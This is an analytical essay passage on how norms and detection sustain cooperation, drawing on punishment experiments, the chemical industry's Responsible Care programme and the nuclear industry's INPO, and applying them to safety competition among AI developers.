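In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) found that people punished more when they were unsure what others had contributed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Students in Bonn played ten rounds in groups of four, and could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player. Each student saw a report of what each of the others had contributed, which was accurate 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time. A false report gave a random number, so it could make a free rider look generous or a contributor look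 mean.

Students punished in 12.8 per cent of the cases where they could when reports were accurate, and in 25.2 per cent when half the reports were false. Each punishment was slightly milder in the second case, but the total still rose. Groups that could punish contributed an average of 16.8 units out of 20 with accurate reports, 16.4 when 90 per cent were accurate, and 11.3 when half were. Groups that could not punish contributed 8.8 when half the reports were accurate, which was not significantly less than 11.3, and they earned significantly more. Even a 10 per cent error rate removed most of the benefit of punishment. In the second half of the game, groups with that error rate did not earn significantly more than groups that could not punish.

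Grechenig and colleagues conclude that a group with poor information may do better to rule out punishment, as courts do when they demand strong proof. This is a problem for groups that rely on social norms, because no judge throws out weak cases before people gossip or show disapproval. However, *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, by Baumann and Friehe, reports an experiment in which uninvolved third parties did consider the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to punish participants who could take money from others. Perhaps people judge more carefully when the free rider's gain doesn't come at their own expense.

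### Better information, votes and rewards

The students in Bonn could not check a doubtful report. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist*, let 240 students in Hamburg pay for more accurate reports. Accuracy was 50 per cent by default, and before each round a student could raise it to 75 or 100 per cent. Full accuracy cost either 0.4 or 2 units from a budget of 22, depending on the version of the experiment.

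Students nearly always bought full accuracy or none. Nicklisch and colleagues had predicted this pattern if people mainly wanted to avoid punishing the wrong person. Students who only wanted the cheapest way to deter free riders would often have settled for 75 per cent accuracy. When information was expensive, students bought only about half as much. In a typical round, 44.7 per cent of the students who had bought information punished someone, compared with 14.3 per cent of those who had not. So people care about accuracy when they can afford it, and most don't punish anyone when they choose not to buy it.

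By the study's estimates, groups in which everyone bought full accuracy would achieve 44 percentage points more of the possible gains from cooperation than groups in which nobody did. Within a group, though, students who bought more information tended to earn less than the others. Checking is therefore, like contributing and punishing, a shared good that each person would rather leave to someone else. Checking also has to continue, and purchases of information fell by only about a quarter between the first and second halves of the game, while punishment fell by half. In versions where students could see who had bought information, they contributed more when others were checking, so knowing they were being checked partly substituted for punishment.

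A group can also change who decides on punishment. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) had groups of five students play 20 rounds, in some cases with the same 10 per cent risk of a false record. Each student earned 50 points a round if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did. In some groups, each member punished independently. In others, the group punished a member only if at least three of the other four voted for it. In a third version, the computer picked one member at random to decide for everyone else.

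With faulty records, students earned an average of 57.97 points under voting, 50.92 under individual punishment and 45.93 when one person decided. Voting worked mainly by stopping people from punishing members whom the records correctly showed as contributors. Some students tried to punish these members, often perhaps in revenge, but almost never won a majority. Punishment by vote also did not significantly discourage contributors from contributing again.

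Voting filtered out spite better than it filtered out mistakes, because all the voters saw the same false record. Faulty records still reduced earnings under voting, from 65.18 points to 57.97. If each of the four others had observed a contributor separately, with a 10 per cent risk of error, at least three of them would have been wrong about that contributor only about once in 270 times. So voting is a much better safeguard against mistakes when voters have independent evidence than when they all rely on the same record.

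In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let participants move between groups with different arrangements for punishment. Participants tended to favour a central authority when contributions were hard to observe, and punishment by their peers when information was perfect. But a central authority needs information too. In the voting experiment, the randomly chosen member who decided for everyone did no better than individuals acting on their own.

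Groups can also reward contributors instead of punishing free riders. In *Costly Rewards Sustain Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pan, Li and colleagues compared rewards from a central authority with rewards from fellow members when individual contributions were not fully visible. Central rewards generally produced the most cooperation, and participants preferred them, but rewards from fellow members were the most efficient. Mistakes in rewarding may also do less harm than mistakes in punishing, because a contributor who goes unrewarded has less reason to be angry than one who is fined.

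A group can sometimes observe its total even when it can't observe its members, as the honesty experiments did with average reports. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (Duell et al., 2023) examined groups that could commit in advance to penalizing everyone if total cooperation fell short of a target. Suppose all three players in the token game lose 15 tokens unless all three contribute. A player's own choice affects the penalty only when both others contribute. A selfish player therefore faces the same incentives as the conditional cooperator with the 15-token discomfort, and contributes only if more than two thirds sure that both others will.

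The penalty works without anyone knowing what each player did, but it makes the water cart case more like the log case, because one person's failure now hurts everyone. Players still need a good reason to trust that the others will do their part.

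## Whether norms bind companies as well as people

The participants in these experiments were individuals, but meeting many collective obligations depends largely on what companies do. Lovett's case for norms is that people are disposed to absorb and follow them. A company doesn't absorb norms as a child does, and it feels no guilt, so its inner cost of breaking a norm in the fishing-lake model would be zero. A norm can therefore influence a company only through the people who run it and work there, or through its expected profits.

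### How norms get into a company, and what keeps them out

Many employees learn norms from their profession before any company hires them. An engineer who would be ashamed to approve an unsafe design may refuse to do so for any employer. Leaders also care what their peers think of them, and even in a closed meeting, a chief executive doesn't want to hear that their company is behind the rest. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the US chemical industry's trade association considered embarrassment its most effective way to pressure members.

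Concern for its reputation with customers and regulators can lead a company to follow a norm that nobody there has internalised. Customers can buy elsewhere, and regulators can inspect more often. But reputation depends only on what outsiders can see, which may be a membership badge rather than the company's conduct.

Owners may object to a norm that reduces their returns. In *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, Collins argues that the obligations of companies and states are never too demanding. On this view, a company can't escape an obligation just because meeting it would ask too much of its members or frustrate something the company deeply and permissibly wants. If Collins is right, lost returns are a poor excuse. But owners can still dismiss a manager who sacrifices returns, so norms probably have more influence where a few owners share them.

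Managers can likewise replace or intimidate reluctant staff. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. A few weeks earlier, its operator, Transocean, had commissioned a survey of the crew. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) reports in *Changing Business as Usual* that 46 per cent of those surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. An engineer who had worked on one of BP's North Sea platforms, and later resigned, told the commission that nobody there was ever asked to cut corners, but that the pressure to control costs often led people to do so.

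Competition can remove norms from an industry even if no manager abandons them. Suppose companies sell a product for 100 and spend 95 to make it. If one company spends another 6 on safety that customers cannot see, it loses 1 on every sale. It eventually closes and leaves the market to its careless rivals, whereas an honest person in a dishonest town becomes poorer but stays honest.

A company's conduct can also vary with where it operates. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked in offshore oil and gas was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributes this to differences in regulation and safety culture. Any norms these companies had at headquarters did not produce the same results in both regions.

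### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's public image was already deteriorating, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company could do little to repair its own reputation. Nash, who has studied environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

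The Canadian chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its own version in October 1989 and required all its members to join. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the programme as an attempt to change corporate culture fundamentally, and report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

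US members accepted ten principles, which included reporting hazards promptly and putting health, safety and the environment first when planning products and processes. Six codes set out more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and specialists, but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large they should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

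Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the programme, but had expelled none by 2000. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it. Competition law also limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

### Whether members polluted less

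Responsible Care was therefore a large test of whether norms, peer pressure and shared advice could change companies without formal punishment. King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

The emissions figures came from reports that US law requires plants to file. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far the actual figure was above or below the prediction.

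Companies with well-known names were more likely to be members in 1990, as were companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch. This fits the idea that companies joined to protect their reputations. But members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to the rest of their branch. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2 points.

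King and Lenox suggest that membership may have made good and bad companies look alike and given each some protection from criticism, so members had less reason to improve. However, their statistical model explained little of the variation between companies. When they allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or have already made the easiest improvements. It is safest to conclude that King and Lenox found no sign of a benefit but did not prove harm.

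The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to account for companies choosing whether to join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. The paper therefore uses circumstances at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Political pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly change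 emissions from its plant in Louisiana. This method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution at another.

The published version of this research, from 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, roughly equal to losing four years of the industry's usual progress. An earlier version mostly found no effect on pollution per employee, though some calculations showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of any harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme made the average member pollute less.

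Membership does seem to have reduced accidents, though the size of this benefit is also uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which companies have to report. Their main published estimate is that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

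One explanation is that accidents of this kind are hard to hide and immediately damage the whole industry's reputation, while outsiders need data and expert analysis to notice a rise in emissions. Another is that companies have more to gain from preventing accidents, which can destroy their equipment and injure their workers. In either case, the programme seems to have had more effect where companies already had stronger reasons to act.

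### What changed when outsiders began to check

In 2002 the association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care that replaced the old codes with a new management system and required members to obtain certificates from independent auditors. Certification started in 2005, and all members had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. This should have made it harder to join without making an effort.

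Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

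The content of the audits may explain these results. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic and colleagues explain that the certificate shows that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but doesn't require any particular level of emissions. The programme had also lost some of its importance. By 2002, government regulation covered 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The results therefore count against certifying management systems, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if auditors measured pollution itself and companies suffered for doing badly.

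### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote safety at every commercial plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry.

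The oil spill commission describes how INPO worked by 2011, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Teams of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. About a third of each team were permanent inspectors, and about a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest were nuclear workers from other companies who joined for a single inspection. Each team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, watching staff work and respond to simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged box-ticking and spelled out the responsibilities of each job, so it tried to influence the people running the plant as well as their procedures.

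INPO gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read out the grades to the chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the result on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant would shut down. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Esteem mattered much more at these meetings than it does among strangers, because the executives knew one another, understood the work and had accurate information.

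Financial and legal pressure reinforced INPO's grades. The industry's insurer could see the grades and charged safer plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance. The blogger Devanney adds that under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, plants in effect insured one another. INPO kept its grades from the public but reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant.

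Peer pressure alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO needed the regulator's help to win a dispute with the owner. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut, and an industry panel condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies then took INPO more seriously.

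### What the nuclear safety record can show

The oil spill commission reports that US plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after INPO's founding, and that a measure of collective radiation accidents has fallen sixfold since the 1980s. These figures fit the view that INPO made plants safer, but they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because regulators, insurers and plant owners were all responding to Three Mile Island at the same time. Owners also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

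Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but they had no such comparison group for INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in industries where almost every company joins a programme at once.

Meltdowns are also too rare to settle the question. The United States had no further meltdowns in the three decades after Three Mile Island, a period of roughly 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Even if the true risk were one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be more than one in three.

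INPO's strong peer pressure, even when backed by a regulator that could step in, did not always prevent serious decline. At a 1998 hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999), Senator Joseph Lieberman said that Connecticut's four nuclear plants had once been among the best run in the industry. All four then shut down, and the regulator put them on its list of the most problematic plants. Lieberman also cited government auditors who had criticised the regulator for not making plants correct their problems promptly.

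### Why the two industries differed

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked companies' conduct | The companies themselves | Inspectors and peers who visited each plant |
| What one company's failure could do to the others | Damage their reputation and bring stricter regulation | Threaten their permission to operate |
| Number of companies | About 1,500, of which up to 160 were members | 26 by 2011, all of them members |
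| Authority in reserve | An association that had never expelled anyone | A regulator that could close plants, and an insurer that could withdraw cover |

Companies don't each become more careful just because an accident at one would hurt them all. Suppose a safety measure costs a company 3 million dollars and lowers its chance of a major accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the company 200 million dollars, the measure saves it only 2 million on average, so the company won't pay for it. If the accident would also cost each of 25 other companies 200 million dollars, the first company's calculation is unchanged, but the measure would save the others a total of 50 million on average. They have a strong reason to make sure the first company takes it.

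Each of the 25 would still prefer the others to pay for the inspections. INPO dealt with this second-order problem by charging companies according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget of 99 million dollars came to a little under a million per reactor. Such an arrangement was easier among 26 companies than it would be among 1,500, where companies that don't join can still benefit from the improved reputation. Like Ostrom's villagers, the nuclear companies paid for their own inspectors rather than relying on volunteers for enforcement.

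Nuclear companies also had less to fear from cooperating. King and Lenox report that regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that the oil industry has many more companies and projects, with more varied technology. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* says that joint action by oil executives raises more serious concerns under competition law, and that companies would worry about revealing their technical secrets.

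An industry body may also have conflicting aims. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, wrote safety standards for drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect what almost any company could easily achieve rather than best practice. The chemical association that ran Responsible Care had begun as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation. It could serve them by improving their public image even if they polluted as much as before.

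With only two main cases, which differ in many ways, nobody can say how much each condition contributed. The certification studies come closest to testing one condition, outside checks, and they found no measurable benefit. But Responsible Care introduced auditors as part of a wider overhaul, so the studies cannot fully separate the auditors' effect from that of the other changes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO had impartial checks and a regulator behind it, and its inspectors examined how people actually ran the plants.

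## AI developers who cannot see each other's safety effort

INPO's inspectors could spend two weeks watching a crew run a reactor. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, know far less about how careful their rivals are. A developer's safety effort is the time, money and restraint it puts into making its systems safe. This includes testing a system before release, studying how it might harm people, and delaying or abandoning it if it fails. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can push companies to put less effort into safety than they would prefer. Developers would then be in much the same position as the two fishers on the lake, except that they cannot see each other's effort.

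### Whether developers have a collective obligation

Lovett doesn't discuss AI, so applying the fair-share theory to developers is an inference. Lovett's rough test is whether there is a very serious goal that people must coordinate to reach. Preventing an AI catastrophe, such as the failure of a system that runs a national power grid, is clearly serious enough if the risk is real. It also seems to require coordination. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival companies in which the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, whichever company owns that system. Either company could therefore cause a catastrophe alone, and a company that pauses cannot remove the danger if its rival carries on.

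A critic might reply that this overcomplicates the matter. The leading developers are few and easy to identify, and each controls its own systems, so each has an ordinary individual duty not to expose other people to serious risk. Someone who drives with faulty brakes can't excuse it by pointing to other cars with faulty brakes, and doesn't need to inspect those cars to know what to do. Likewise, a developer's duty would not lapse because its rivals are careless.

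The critic is right about each developer's own systems. A company can test a system, delay it or abandon it without anyone's cooperation. But if all developers except one did so, the remaining one could still cause the catastrophe. The individual duty also does not specify how much risk each developer may impose. Suppose society could reasonably accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster a year, and each developer's work carries a chance of 0.5 per cent. One such developer stays within the limit, but ten together create a risk of nearly 5 per cent, although none does anything that would be unacceptable on its own. Somebody has to decide how to divide the acceptable risk among the developers, and no single developer can do that.

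So developers plausibly have both individual duties and a collective obligation. The individual duty is the minimum each developer owes, whatever the others do. The collective obligation adds tasks they can complete only together, such as agreeing on a common standard, keeping to a safe pace and making it possible to check who complies. Collins's doubts about the duties of unorganised groups carry less weight here, because they concern large groups rather than small ones like this.

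### Why safety effort is hard to see

Developers run most of their tests internally and have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Customers cannot judge a system's safety themselves. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software. Even the developer may not know how safe its system is, because engineers find it hard to explain the decisions of a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, and cannot test every possible input. An overconfident company can therefore fall short of an agreement without intending to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has.

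Published reports only partly show how much effort a developer puts into safety. A report that describes eighteen passed tests looks the same whether the developer ran eighteen tests or twenty. Safety spending doesn't reveal much either, because a company can spend a great deal on research that has no bearing on the systems it releases. Safety effort also has no standard unit, whereas chemical companies had to report their emissions in standard units that let outsiders compare one plant with another.

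A good record can also be a matter of luck. Suppose that a careless release has a 5 per cent chance of causing visible harm, and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. A careless developer would then get through ten releases without an incident about 60 per cent of the time, and a careful developer about 90 per cent of the time. An observer who initially thought the developer equally likely to be careless or careful would be only about 60 per cent sure, after ten clean releases, that it was careful. A clean record is even weaker evidence if the harm that matters most is a rare catastrophe.

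### Five conditions that favour cooperation

In a race to build a new kind of system, a company that cuts its safety effort moves ahead of the others, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. If they all do, they end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain from being first, yet don't generally cut safety to get there. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe drugs very costly for the companies that sell them.

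Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. These correspond closely to the numbers in the fishing example, where a fisher takes care if the inner penalty for carelessness, *k*, exceeds 3 − 2*p*.

| Factor | What it means for a developer | Value on the fishing lake |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival will probably be careful | *p* |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 8 |
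| Low exposure | Being the only careful one isn't very costly | 0 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival brings little extra | 9 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are careless | 3 |

Changing one factor can make up for the lack of another. Suppose some customers will pay more for a well-tested system, so that a developer who is careful alone gets 2 instead of 0. Being careful is then the better choice whenever *k* is greater than 1, whatever the developer believes about its rival, so trust is no longer necessary. Close competition makes care less attractive, because a small saving on safety is then more likely to decide who leads.

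The argument depends on leading having some advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that it may not, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. A more serious limitation here is that their analysis assumes each company knows exactly what the other is doing.

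### How a norm might spread among researchers

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, ask when voluntary norms would catch on among AI researchers. They cite a 2019 survey that found at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, and note that such documents often lack effective enforcement.

The simulation contains 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, which might represent laboratories or university departments. Each researcher has an endowment of 1 and either follows a proposed norm, at a cost *c*, or ignores it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, nobody in that group loses anything more. Otherwise, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their endowment with probability *r*. Researchers then compare themselves with others chosen at random and tend to copy those who did better, though they sometimes switch for no reason.

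Following the norm benefits a researcher only when it brings the group up to the threshold. Suppose that half of a group must comply, that half of all researchers currently do, and that *r* × *m* is 0.5. In a group of four, one person's choice is decisive 37.5 per cent of the time, so following the norm is worthwhile if its cost is below about 0.19. In a group of twenty, the choice is decisive only 17.6 per cent of the time, so the cost must be below about 0.09.

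In the simulations, cooperation is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small, and when people think that failure would be likely and severe. Even when the sacrifice is small, cooperation isn't guaranteed. In many versions, the population can be stable either with a mix of cooperators and defectors or with no cooperators at all, and it may spend most of its time in the second state. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, voluntary groups and a few modest rules, because each added demand gives people another reason to reject all of them.

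The small number of leading AI developers is less encouraging if one careless company can cause a disaster, because then all of them have to comply. In a group of four that needs every member to cooperate, if each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, one member's choice is decisive only 12.5 per cent of the time. The highest worthwhile cost is then about 0.06, lower than in the group of twenty that needed only half its members.

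LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that everyone who says they will cooperate does, so their model is better evidence about which norms will attract supporters than about whether those supporters will comply when nobody can check.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) gives a reason to doubt LaCroix and Mohseni's suggestion that overstating the danger of failing to cooperate may do less harm than understating it. It describes two competing AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each laboratory has to decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

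A laboratory that fears falling behind in the race waits for too high a level of risk before it acts. Even a compelling warning may then fail to get laboratories to act together. Sharing evidence doesn't necessarily help, because a rival may suspect that the laboratory has exaggerated the danger to make others slow down. Choosing the most alarming evidence to share makes this suspicion worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify it.

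Under a norm of honest disclosure, a developer would have less reason to suspect that a warning is a trick. But the norm would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily see what a developer has left out. The model suggests that developers could make honest warnings more believable by sharing with one another both their test results and the means to reproduce the tests.

### Secret acceleration

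Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can secretly abandon it. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two companies chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. A company's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. A disaster is possible only when the most advanced system exceeds what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any time and would end both companies' profits.

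Fudenberg and Koh first assume that the companies can see each other's progress. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and constant racing isn't. At levels in between, both patterns are stable, and the companies may be stuck racing even though both would prefer to slow down.

They then suppose that a company's internal systems become visible only on release, after a fixed delay, so a company that secretly accelerates can build up a lead before its rival notices. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to an invented example in which full-speed progress increases a company's own profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year and reduces its rival's at 15 per cent, companies discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The example assumes a constant risk of disaster once a system is ahead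 of safety research.

| Annual rate of disaster | Longest delay at which joint restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | About 11 months |
| 5% | About 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when companies think the risk is moderate. If they think it is small, they race even when they can observe each other, and if they think it is large enough, each has reason to hold back even when unobserved. Shorter delays don't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is also stable whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. They model hidden progress rather than hidden testing. They also assume that the companies don't care about harm to anyone else, and restraint would be easier for companies that did.

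A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds the problem of trust. It reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These are the attitudes of conditional cooperators. In the paper's model, companies can only race or stop for good, each learns of a rival's stop after a random delay, and each suspects that its rival may be a kind that never stops.

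Faster news that a rival has stopped can make companies more likely to race, although still faster news can lead them to stop. In one numerical example, disaster would strike racing companies after one year on average, and each company thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both companies racing and both stopping at once are stable outcomes. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop on trust. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will soon find out and follow.

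In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reads *Racing to Ruin* as showing that any slowdown would require companies to share information and have tools to verify it. That reading is fair for the cases where news travels very slowly or trust is high. The example also suggests that a modest improvement in transparency could fail, or even backfire, between companies that barely trust each other.

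Experiments with people support the worry that carelessness spreads. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that once one competitor acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so. Players kept making unsafe choices even when these carried a substantial risk to themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes such a game, taken from Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies choose between a safe step, which costs money and advances them by 1, and an unsafe one, which advances them by 1.5 but increases their risk of a setback. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the leader takes the final prize. One unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, unless a setback follows. Players learn what their rival did in each round, but real developers would often be reacting to suspicions, and a false suspicion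 could start the same spiral of unsafe choices.

### How much detection a norm needs

The fishing example can show how detection and a norm work together. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders detect a careless developer, and let *S* be the resulting penalty, such as a fine or lost customers. Care pays when

*k* + *qS* > 3 − 2*p*.

For a company, *k* depends on its leaders and staff. Suppose *k* is 1, *S* is 5, and the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or not, so *p* is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 2, and *q* must exceed 0.2.

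A detection rate of one in five is harder to achieve than it sounds, because carelessness has to leave a trace that outsiders can see, someone has to recognise it, and they have to be able to prove it. If each of these steps has a 50% chance of happening, the detection rate *q* is only 0.125. The table shows how much trust the same developer needs as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of detection, *q* | Trust needed for care to pay |
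|---|---|
| 0.4 | Any above zero |
| 0.2 | Above 50% |
| 0.1 | Above 75% |
| 0.05 | Above 87.5% |
| 0 | No level is enough |

When *q* falls to zero, the penalty drops out and only *k* remains, as in the original fishing example. A developer with a *k* of 1 is then careless even if it is certain that its rival is careful. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, it needs a *k* above 2 to be careful itself. Some organisations may have staff with standards that strong, but competition can weaken those standards.

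Larger penalties can make up for poor detection, as with the fines on the lake, but no company can pay more than it owns. Askell and colleagues note that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst disasters. Mistaken penalties raise the detection rate needed. In this example, it rises from 0.2 to 0.25 if a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of being penalised by mistake.

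Trust also depends on detection. A developer who learns that *q* has fallen can infer that its rival now has less reason to be careful. If *p* falls to zero as a result, *q* has to exceed 0.4 before being careful is in the developer's interest again. It can therefore take twice as much detection to restore a norm between these developers as to preserve it.

### What a developer should do

Under Lovett's theory, people who work for an AI developer should internalise a good norm where one exists. That includes criticising companies that break it, which they can only do if they can see what those companies are doing. Where no norm exists, they should help to establish one, preferably one where others can check compliance. A norm of letting outsiders repeat a safety test is easier to enforce than a norm of testing thoroughly, because everyone can see which companies have refused.

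A developer that follows we-reasoning does its part in the best joint plan and shows the others that it is willing to do so. Presumably the plan is for all developers to be careful and to advance no faster than safety research allows. We-reasoning is again least helpful to a developer that suspects a rival is not doing its part. Its conclusions also depend on whom a developer counts as "we". People who think as members of their own company or country could reason the same way and conclude that their side should win the race.

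Those who favour organisations would advise developers to set up a body with inspectors and penalties, or to press governments to do so. Such a body directly raises *q* and *S*, and setting one up is the most helpful advice when *k* is low. National law may not be enough, because Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies can generally move elsewhere fairly easily. The inspectors would also need tests that measure safety reasonably well, or they would punish careful developers and miss careless ones.

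These recommendations are mostly compatible. A developer could keep its own standards, announce what it would do if others joined in, and help pay for inspectors. The recommendations differ most over what a developer is obliged to do while the others hold back. Someone who has internalised a norm still follows it, while a we-reasoner may need some reason to expect cooperation. An advocate of organisations may ask for little beyond reasonable precautions and an effort to reach an enforceable agreement.

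### "If we stop, a less careful rival will lead"

A developer may think it irresponsible to hold back if it believes that a worse company would take its place, and it can be right. If there would be a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe with a careful company in the lead and a 10 per cent risk with its rival in the lead, the world is safer with the careful company ahead.

But staying in the race may change those risks. Suppose competition makes both companies hurry, raising their risks to 8 and 16 per cent. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 12 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the careful company had dropped out and left its rival to proceed alone. Racing would lower the overall risk only if the careful company won more than three quarters of the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning. Others may steal the leader's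 technology, and the leader may lose control of its own systems, in which case nobody gets the advantage of winning. In one of the paper's payoff tables, an agent whose opponent doesn't race gains nothing by racing.

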